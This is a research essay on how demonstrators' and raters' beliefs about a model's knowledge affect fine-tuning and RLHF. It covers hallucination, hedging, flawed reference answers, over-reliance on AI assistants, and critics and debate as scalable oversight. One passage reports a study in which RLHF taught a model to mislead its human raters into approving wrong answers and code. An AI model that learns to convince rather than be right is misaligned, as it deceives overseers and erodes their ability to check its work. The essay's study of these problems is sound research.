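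Low agreement between raters makes it more plausible that their beliefs about the model affect their choices. When two answers seem about equally good, a small change in what a rater thinks of the model could decide which one they pick. But random disagreement also makes this effect harder to detect, so a study needs many more raters.

The two kinds of error affect training differently. Random errors weaken the preference signal but mostly don't reverse it. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some labels at random. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers took 16.3% reversed labels in that model and 32.6% in a larger one.

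Errors concentrated on close calls did far more damage. When Wu reversed the hardest-to-separate 30% of pairs, the signal nearly disappeared, while reversing the easiest 30% left it largely intact. A shared belief about a model's competence would also act mainly on close calls, but it would be unlikely to reverse all of them, so raters probably wouldn't distort the data as much as Wu's test did.

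Wu could measure the damage because the test labels were unchanged. A developer usually gets test labels from the same raters who supplied the training labels. If those raters share a wrong belief about the model, the belief will affect both sets of labels, and the reward model can score well on the test by reproducing its effect.

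## What do demonstrations teach a model whose knowledge was misjudged?

A demonstration can contain anything its writer knows, whereas a model has usually written both of the answers that raters compare, so those answers are unlikely to contain much that similar models couldn't produce. A housing lawyer who names three rulings from memory in a demonstration can't see whether the model knows them. If the lawyer overestimates the model, the demonstration trains it to write as if it knew things it doesn't.

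### The lawyer who knows and the model that doesn't

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman compared a pretrained network to a store of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to read answers out of that store. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "sci-fi". The network already has this fact, so it learns only the habit of giving correct answers. If another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo", but the pretraining data never mentioned the film, the network learns to give an answer even when it has none stored. Researchers call the resulting plausible inventions hallucinations.

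Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, retold the argument in more detail. When the model doesn't know the answer, it may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. Developers want training to generalise, so this problem gets worse as training works better. Taking more care over the answers doesn't help, because even a correct answer teaches the wrong lesson if the model doesn't know it.

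Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than models also trained with RLHF. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. A third asked why a network that can change all its weights wouldn't just learn the new fact.

### Imitation as guessing

The argument also has a mathematical form. Let x be the text of an answer, and let h be something the writer knew and the model doesn't. A model that imitates its demonstrations as well as possible gives each text the probability

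P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

Here P(h) is how likely the model considers each h, and P(x | h) is how likely a writer who knew h would be to write x. The sum averages over everything the writer might have known. Drawing a text from this average is equivalent to picking an h at random, according to P(h), and then writing what a person who had actually observed h would write.

Suppose a tenant asks when a certain rent law took effect. From its pretraining, the model gives 2004 a 40% chance, 2005 a 35% chance and 2006 a 25% chance. The lawyers who wrote the demonstrations knew such dates and stated them without hedging. A model that imitates them perfectly will therefore answer "2004" 40% of the time, "2005" 35% and "2006" 25%, and will never say "I'm not sure", because no lawyer did. If its probabilities are accurate, it will be right 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. Always naming the most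 likely year would raise its accuracy to 40%, but the model would still sound more certain than it should.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the same result for agents that learn from a better-informed teacher:

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | f(s) = o]

When the student observes o, it learns the average of what the teacher does in all the situations s that look like o to the student. In one example, an agent faces four doors. The first needs a code and earns 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points each. A teacher who knows which door earns 2 points opens it at once. A student that can't get this information learns to pick one of the three at random and averages −2/3 of a point, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code.

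Demonstrations don't teach a model how to find information that the demonstrators already have. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives an example in which people train a fruit-picking robot. If they have information that the robot lacks, they have no reason to explore, so the robot never sees how to find things out. Likewise, a lawyer who remembers the rulings never demonstrates looking them up, which is what a model with a worse memory most needs to learn.

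Mistakes can also build on each other. In the *RAIL* (2026) experiments, students that couldn't see what their teachers saw drifted into situations the teachers had never demonstrated, and then failed to recover. A model that has just cited an invented ruling is in a similar position, since no lawyer has demonstrated how to continue from there.

The theorem by Weihs and colleagues assumes that the student fits the demonstrations perfectly and never gains the information it lacks. A language model can learn some new facts during training, so the theorem describes its behavior on new questions better than its behavior on questions from its training data.

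### When "I don't know" is the better answer

To see what false certainty costs, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model whose best guess is right 40% of the time can expect

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × c

from guessing. This is negative once c exceeds 2/3, so the model should then abstain. If a wrong date costs the tenant 4 points, the best guess averages −2, and the perfect imitator, which is right only 34.5% of the time, averages about −2.3.

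The training formula for demonstrations has no term for c. "I don't know" and a false date both differ from the lawyer's words, and the formula does not measure which would harm the tenant more.

Reinforcement learning can penalize wrong answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 to answer trivia questions, giving it 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. As the questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often when "I don't know" also scored −3, and abstained more often when it scored 0.

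### Experiments with facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, cite versions of the argument that go back to 2021. They tested it on Google's PaLM 2-S with short factual questions. To find out what the model knew, they sampled 170 answers to each question, using different example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

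The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the harm was clear. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Across all the datasets, a simple formula fitted the results well:

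test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model had learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole dataset. So learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning to answer with a known one raised it. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The network can learn a new fact, but it then gets other questions wrong.

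Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other well-known facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers left out the unknown facts, which is good evidence that those facts caused the loss, rather than fine-tuning itself.

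Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled the model's knowledge more tightly by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They used further pretraining to teach the model the facts for 2,000 of them and left the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four kinds of fact. When, for example, every university question was about an unknown person, the model's accuracy on the universities of people it did know fell by more than half. Accuracy fell much less when some of the university questions were still about known people, but without those questions, even a small number of unknown facts caused a severe drop.

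Specialist demonstrations could easily create this worst case. If a developer hires experts in a field that the model barely knows, nearly every demonstration in that field will be beyond what it knows. This is an inference, because in all these experiments the researchers selected or invented the unknown facts, and no writer held any belief about the model. The experiments show what happens when demonstrations go beyond a model's knowledge, but not how often raters' overestimates lead to such demonstrations.

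### Demonstrations in ordinary training data

Real demonstrations are longer and messier than trivia questions, and each one may mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied 3,468 demonstrations from Open Assistant, a public collection written by volunteers. They split each answer into single claims and questioned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model about each one. The model knew 79.4% of the claims that required factual knowledge.

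This figure doesn't measure how much the volunteers overestimated Qwen 3, because they wrote their answers by 2023 and the model appeared in 2025. It does suggest that developers who reuse old demonstrations will create a mismatch whatever the original writers believed. The test of knowledge was also quite generous, since a claim could count as known if the model produced it in reply to only two of five questions.

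Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known claims in the demonstrations while keeping the prompts and the number of demonstrations the same. They asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Factual claims in the demonstrations | Claims in the biographies that Wikipedia supported | Biographies the model declined to write |
|---|---|---|
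| All known | 51.8% | 214 |
| Half known | 39.5% | 13 |
| None known | 39.1% | 4 |

The harm grew steadily in the trivia experiments, but here demonstrations with half their claims unknown to the model did as much harm as those with all their claims unknown. The all-unknown demonstrations were also shorter, which makes this comparison less reliable.

The number of refusals is more surprising, because each of the three training sets contained 302 demonstrations of declining to answer. These demonstrations had a large effect when the others kept to what the model knew, and almost none when the others confidently stated things it didn't know. So a lawyer who carefully writes "I don't know" in a few demonstrations may achieve little if colleagues overestimate the model in the rest.

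Kang and colleagues had already proposed an explanation. When a model can't answer a training question from its own knowledge, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. To test this, they trained Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new questions, the model still favoured the right letter when the subject was familiar, but shifted towards B and C as familiarity decreased. By the same logic, if the unfamiliar demonstrations all contain precise names and dates, the model will produce precise names and dates when a question is unfamiliar.

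Models seem to lose less existing knowledge when trained on ordinary data than in the trivia experiments. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned their small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by another language model. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the best level any of their training runs reached, but only 2.6 points below where it had started.

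Later stages of training can also repair some of the harm, as Schulman and Goldberg expected. Becker and colleagues tested the public versions of the open model OLMo 3 from each stage. The share of supported claims in its biographies was 30.7% after demonstrations, 45.7% after training on preferences, and 51.8% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. But on a broader set of 500 topics, the same stages made almost no difference.

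### Forgetting, bluffing or bad scoring?

Researchers disagree about why unknown facts do this damage. If Schulman is right that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, all unknown facts should be about equally harmful. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names, but by no more than 4 with the codes. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, names that were part word and part code did intermediate damage.

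Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the network stores in a similar way. In their mathematical account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score that the model gives to "Greece" as the location of Milan:

change in score = size of the update × overlap between "Bergadena" and "Milan" inside the network

After enough updates of this kind, "Greece" overtakes "Italy" as the model's answer for Milan's country. A random code overlaps much less with "Milan", so training the model on the code's country does little harm.

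This is strong evidence about facts that the model used to get right. But Schulman's argument is mainly about questions that the model could never have answered, and the held-out test contained none of those, so it can't show whether the model also learned to bluff. A model could also treat the coded places as a special category and bluff only about them. The refusals in Becker's experiment suggest that interference and bluffing may well be separate problems. Interference explains why models lose knowledge, and bluffing explains why they don't admit to lacking it.

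Dang and colleagues found another possible cause in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. After learning unknown facts, the models gave less weight to the person's name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. Accuracy also fell by 17 to 19 points on tasks worded like the original, but by only 6 or 7 points on tasks worded differently, whether or not they meant the same thing as the original. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding by Ghosal and colleagues that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can make a model ignore what is specific to the subject and give a generic answer.

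One of Kaplan's results makes it less likely that the damage starts with the change in attention. When training could change only the attention layers, the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts and still answered 93.1% of the held-out questions correctly. Training attention alone on unfamiliar examples did little harm, so the damage seems to occur only when the model learns the facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination mainly to pretraining and testing rather than to demonstrations. They proved that a well-calibrated pretrained model will make some factual errors even if its training data contain none. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, for example, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model therefore invents facts before it has seen any demonstrations. Kalai and colleagues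 argue that the problem then persists because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose that tests instead tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. For t = 0.4 the penalty is 2/3 of a point, which gives the same break-even point as in the tenant example.

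Becker's biographies support part of this view. Even when the model knew every factual claim in the demonstrations, 48% of the claims it then made were unsupported, so mismatched demonstrations can't be the only cause of hallucination. But pretraining and scoring don't explain why Kaplan's model lost knowledge only when its demonstrations contained unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues also count only errors on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning as hallucinations, while Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood.

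### When the writer underestimates the model

A writer who underestimates the model may write at length about things it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues provide the best evidence about such demonstrations, although they again selected facts by testing the model. They compared training sets of equal size that differed in how well the model knew the facts in them.

| Facts in the training set | Correct on all test questions | Correct on facts the model only sometimes got right |
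|---|---|---|
| Always right before training | 40.5% | 60.1% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 69.9% |
| Rarely right | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 52.9% |

These results are from when training was stopped at the best point. The easiest facts taught the model the format of the task and worked better than unknown ones. But training on them left the model about 10 points worse at recalling half-known facts than training on half-known facts did. Demonstrations that are too easy can therefore limit a model as well as waste the writer's time. The cause seems to be a lack of practice at retrieving uncertain knowledge, rather than the shortage of attention that affected the helpdesk's laypeople.

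An underestimate can also teach needless hedging. Suppose the lawyer knows the three rulings but doubts that the model does, and so writes "check this in a legal database". By the same averaging formula, the model learns to hedge wherever the writers hedged, even where it could have given the answer. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a mistake loses 2/3 of a point, and a hedge scores 0, then a model that would be right 95% of the time averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.92 points, by answering.

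Kang and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained one model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and it learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar. They trained another on the same number of "I don't know" answers but assigned them to questions regardless of what the model knew. This second model said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. Writers who hedge in the wrong places could therefore teach a model to withhold answers it has. But real writers don't hedge at random. They probably hedge more on questions they find hard, so a model could learn to hedge on those questions instead of the ones it can't answer.

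*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shows that models can inherit underconfidence from their training labels. The paper compares versions of a Qwen model trained to state their confidence using labels from different sources. One source was how often the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, and another was an estimate taken from its internal activity. On about 13% of questions, the repeated-answer measure was far below the internal estimate and understated the true accuracy by 38 points. The version trained on repeated answers copied this error, while the version trained on the internal estimate mostly avoided it. No people supplied these labels, so the result applies to human writers only by analogy.

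Goldberg predicted a related problem with training one model on another's answers. The student may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the model it copies didn't know the answer. Goldberg inferred this from the argument and did not test it.

The same reasoning applies to tools. If writers demonstrate using a calculator for every multiplication, a model that could do most of them unaided will use one too. None of the experiments above measured this effect. In many settings, needless tool use may be a less serious error than making things up, since an unnecessary search takes a few seconds and an invented ruling could make the tenant lose the case.

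Finally, imitation can limit a model to the writer's level. If writers solve 80% of a set of problems and the model could solve 95%, a perfect imitator solves 80% and reproduces the writers' mistakes on the rest. A model can escape this limit if different writers make different mistakes. If 80% of writers would get each problem right, a model that always gives the most common answer gets every problem right. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help when the writers share a misconception, or when they all choose a slow, simple method because they think the model can't manage a better one. How much human demonstrations hold back capable models is an open question, and the studies of unknown facts provide little evidence about it.

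### Finding out what the model knows

The most direct remedy is to test what the model knows before deciding what to put in the demonstrations. The main obstacle is the amount of computation this takes. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to classify one dataset of short questions. Becker and colleagues sampled only ten answers per claim, but they also needed a second, stronger model to split each demonstration into claims, write the questions and judge the answers. The results apply only to the model tested, so each new model has to be tested separately.

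Developers can remove demonstrations of facts the model doesn't know. In Gekhman's experiments, this prevented nearly all of the damage from training past the best stopping point and barely reduced performance at that point. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes other early work in which training on facts the model was likely to get right beat training on everything. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta followed the same principle by matching Llama 3's demonstrations to what the model had learned in pretraining.

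Another option is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". When half the training facts were unknown, Gekhman's ordinary model answered every test question and got 43% right. The model trained on the relabelled answers responded to 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Under the scoring rule used for the tenant, relabelling gives a higher score if a mistake loses more than about 0.2 points.

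Long answers are harder to fix because one demonstration may contain dozens of claims. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of rewriting the Open Assistant answers. The numbers below are for the 500 biographies, and the numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages.

| How the researchers prepared the demonstrations | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
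|---|---|---|---|
| Left them as written | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| Removed claims to which the model gave a low probability | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Removed claims that the model could not recall when questioned | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

The strict filter removed more than three-quarters of the false claims, but also half the true ones. The milder filter removed about a third of the false claims and kept almost all the true ones, so it may be the better choice when a user can check the answer. The strict filter also caused the model to refuse 30 of 541 requests in a test of following instructions. Oddly, most of these were for creative writing, which required hardly any facts.

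Sometimes developers want the model to learn new facts, so they can't filter them out. For this case, Dang and colleagues developed KnownPatch, which trains the model on the unknown facts first and finishes with a small amount of known material. When known facts made up the last 20% of training, accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order worked much less well, so the order of the demonstrations matters as well as their content.

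Kaplan and colleagues instead use a penalty, like the one in RLHF, that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. With the penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. On the Alpaca data, the penalty also protected most of the model's knowledge without making its answers less popular with an AI judge. The experiments didn't test whether the penalty also stops a model from bluffing.

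### Training on the model's own answers

Training a model on its own answers doesn't ensure that it learns only from what it already knows, because it also hallucinates. Becker and colleagues tested FLAME, which replaces the human answers to factual questions with the model's own. The resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on the original demonstrations. Checking the model's answers against Wikipedia first and keeping only the supported claims raised the share of supported claims in the biographies from 36% to 42%, although the total number of true claims fell by more than a quarter.

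What the model can see while it writes also matters. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a reasoning model write solutions to mathematics problems, either on its own or with a correct solution in view. They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct solutions of one kind or the other. Before training, the model scored 55% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It scored 51% after training on the solutions it had written on its own, and 20% after training on those it had written with a correct solution in view.

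In a test on 100 problems, the solutions written with help were about a seventh as long as those written without it, and used about 9 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" per solution, compared with 183. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned a confident style that works only for someone who already has the answer. The difference in length could explain part of the drop, but the result is what the knowledge-mismatch argument predicts, because the writer and the learner were the same model and differed only in what they could see.

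Human experts often write demonstrations under similar conditions, with a reference solution open or already knowing the answer. A correct and elegant proof may be a poor demonstration if it leaves out the false starts and checks that someone without the answer would need. It might help to ask experts to solve the problem before they see the reference and to keep their checks in the final text, but the experiment by Kim and colleagues involved no human writers, so it did not test this.

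## What changes when the model knows more than the rater?

A lawyer who writes a demonstration usually knows things that the model doesn't, but in much rating work the model now knows more than the rater. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small model, on the same questions. The questions covered academic knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and spotting deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 69% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 50% of the time.

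The curse of knowledge doesn't apply directly when the model knows more than the rater, because a rater who has never heard of a ruling has no extra knowledge to set aside. Nickerson's anchoring still applies, but the rater now starts from too low an estimate of what the model knows.

Few raters know less than the model about everything. A housing lawyer may know how the local court treats late rent, but know only a fraction of the rulings the model read about in pretraining. Whether the rater or the model knows more can change from one prompt to the next, and the rater may not notice.

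### Rejecting what looks wrong, accepting what sounds right

Suppose the notice period for an eviction rose from two months to four last spring, and the model correctly answers "four". A rater who still relies on the old rule will mark the answer wrong. Now suppose the model adds an invented section number in a confident, well-organised paragraph. A rater who doesn't know the section numbers, and who takes fluency as a sign of knowledge, will accept it without checking.

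Anchoring should make raters too harsh on a model that knows more than they do, while fluency should make them too generous. The same rater could easily make both mistakes, rejecting answers that contradict their beliefs and accepting answers on subjects where they have no beliefs.

Two rates describe such a rater. The hit rate is the share of correct answers they approve, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they approve. If they compare a correct answer with a wrong one, pick whichever they approve, and toss a coin when they approve both or neither, then

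P(correct answer wins) = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

The table applies this to three imaginary raters. Its last two columns show the average reward for answering if an approved answer earns 1 point and a rejected one earns 0. "I don't know" earns 0.5, so a model should answer only when the average is higher than that.

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answer beats wrong one | Reward for answering when the model is right 60% of the time | Reward when it is right 30% of the time |
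|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Rejects the unfamiliar | 50% | 10% | 70% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Accepts the fluent | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The two biased raters produce identical data when they compare right answers with wrong ones, so a reward model trained on either rater's choices learns the same weak preference for the truth. Their data differ once the model answering the questions can decline to answer. The rater who rejects unfamiliar answers then trains that model to refuse even questions it usually gets right, while the rater who accepts fluent answers trains it to answer questions it usually gets wrong.

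When raters share a common misconception, the reward model can learn to prefer it to the correct answer. For example, if raters approve 30% of correct answers on some point and 80% of answers that repeat the misconception, the correct answer wins only 25% of comparisons.

### Which error spreads further?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that wrongful acceptance is a more serious error than wrongful rejection. Wrongful acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongful rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer.

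An experiment with AI graders complicates that argument. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using the same rewards as in the table. Before training, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, could name 187 capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. Its 750 training questions included twelve other such capitals, all of which it answered correctly, but a strict AI grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer for 98% of the 187, though none of them had been in the training data. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused questions right, so it had not lost the answers.

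Yue and Vance then set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and left the others unchanged. They used a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. So a dozen wrongful rejections, whether by a person or a program, can make a model stop answering questions across a whole category of its knowledge.

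Students generalized much less from wrongful acceptances. One grader approved wrong answers by an arbitrary rule with no pattern to learn. Its students kept giving the wrong answers it had rewarded during training, but their wrong answers to new questions met the rule no more often than chance. Leniency still led to more wrong answers, because students of a lenient grader never learned to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with such a grader, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

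Whether a grader's error spreads to new questions seems to depend mainly on whether it follows something the model can recognise. Questions about the capital of a former state are identifiable from their wording, so the model can learn to refuse them. Yue and Vance also found that graders that rewarded long answers made students write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Human raters who approve whatever sounds fluent would therefore probably spread their error too, through style rather than subject matter. This is an inference from small models, short questions and graders that were not people.

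### When the expert's answer is the wrong one

The clearest evidence of wrongful rejection comes from tests that experts wrote for AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically finish each one in about a day or less. The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

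A mismatch with a reference answer always has two possible explanations, and the sensible one depends on how good the model is. Let r be the chance that the reference is right and q the chance that the model is right. If two wrong answers never coincide, then

P(model right, given a mismatch) = (1 − r) × q / (1 − r × q)

Suppose 90% of the reference answers are right. When a model that is right 40% of the time disagrees with the reference, the model is right in only 6% of cases, so the rater can safely mark it wrong. When a model that is right 95% of the time disagrees, it is right in 66% of cases. A rater who still assumes the weaker model's accuracy will mark the stronger model wrong at each disagreement without checking, and most of those verdicts will be mistakes.

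Larger audits suggest that faulty references are common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six physics tests. In the three tests built from public exercises, they reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and attributed only four of the failures to the model. Many of the others did not involve anyone's beliefs. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference used the equivalent form √6P/18.

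The physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam are a closer parallel to human rating, since experts wrote both the questions and the answers, and most of the errors were in what they wrote. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the audit, largely because the auditors kept only 116 of 202 questions. They had reviewed only questions that the model seemed to fail, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked right. They also read the model's solutions, and a persuasive but wrong solution can mislead an auditor as easily as a rater. For another test, CritPt, the auditors derived the reference answers independently, which reduces that risk. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on 56 of the 70 CritPt problems before anyone repaired the questions, although its published score on all 70 was 32%.

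In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and several AI models to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 as written, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. The revisions also covered defects in formatting and worked solutions, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. On questions where the problem or the reference answer was wrong, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the errors were fixed.

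These audits cover exam writers, and nobody has shown that hired raters reject correct answers at similar rates. But raters who grade against a reference do the same job, usually with less time and no second expert to consult.

### Errors that pass as knowledge

Raters also approve a lot of incorrect work. Casper and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which people with no time limit checked a model's summaries and missed more than half of the critical errors. They cite another study in which people overlooked security holes that an AI assistant had put in their code.

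Training can make such errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers to questions and its computer programs before and after RLHF. After RLHF, they made more mistakes on both tasks and approved many more of the wrong outputs. On the question-answering task, they were also more often completely certain about wrong answers. If raters reward whatever convinces them, the model learns to be convincing, which makes the next round of ratings less reliable.

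It is harder to tell how much of this comes from raters' beliefs about the model's competence. A rater may accept a wrong program because its explanation is persuasive, or because they assume that a model this good must have tested the code. The RLHF experiment measured raters' errors and confidence but not what they thought of the model. The misplaced trust that Steyvers and colleagues measured is consistent with either account.

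### Trusting the assistant too much or too little

Scalable oversight is meant to help raters with tasks they can't judge alone. In one common form, a second AI system checks facts, criticises the answer or argues about it. The rater then has to form a belief about that system's competence as well as the model's.

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured errors in raters' beliefs about an assistant's competence. Raters over-rely on the assistant if they do worse on the cases it gets wrong than they would have alone. They under-rely on it if they still answer incorrectly on the cases it gets right.

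In one study, raters marked 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's replies as accurate or inaccurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

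Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of assistance on separate groups averaging about 72 people each. Some groups saw only search results and quotations from websites, while others also saw the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence. On the 280 sentences, quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% where the assistant was right, but were significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong.

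Whether raters are wrong to defer to an assistant depends on how accurate it is. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, a 15-point gain in rater accuracy when it is right is cancelled by a loss of about 22 points when it is wrong. If it were right 95% of the time, the same gain would outweigh the loss even if raters got every other case wrong. Over-reliance therefore does the most damage on the doubtful cases that developers have the most reason to send to people.

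Jain and colleagues warned raters that the summaries could mislead and that the verdicts could be wrong. Some versions also gave a confidence score for each sentence, such as "low (65%)", and explained that it approximated the chance of a correct verdict. The scores were fairly accurate, yet raters who saw a verdict and its score still over-relied on the assistant. Knowing how reliable an assistant is may not be enough to make people ignore a verdict they have just read. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it.

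Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of raters whose only help was quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, higher than people or the AI achieved alone. In a later round, with a more practised pool of raters, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The assistant was now weaker relative to the raters, who don't seem to have lowered their trust in it to match.

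### When combining people and AI adds little

Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on their wider range of tasks and improved on the AI by only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. There was also little room for improvement, since the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than guessing. Google DeepMind's division of labour worked because its fact-checker was less confident where it was likely to be wrong.

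On 122 questions where the model was unsure, some raters saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. As Xu and colleagues describe the procedure, these raters got no information about how often the model was right. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

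Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. It isn't over-reliance by Jain's definition, because the raters did no worse than unaided raters on the questions the AI got wrong. But they seem to have adopted good suggestions without learning to spot bad ones. They also tended to anchor on the first answer shown and discount the second, even when the second was right.

### Critics and debaters

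A critic gives the rater a specific claim to check, which should be easier than finding the flaw unaided. The 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early OpenAI experiment in which a model trained to find bugs missed fewer of the errors that people had planted in code. However, people who used the model judged programs only slightly better on average, and the difference could have been chance.

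Elasky and colleagues studied how a rater uses criticism by replacing the human with a weaker AI judge. The judge had to decide whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. It saw either the solution and the stronger model's defence of it, or both of these and a critic's opinion. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added almost nothing.

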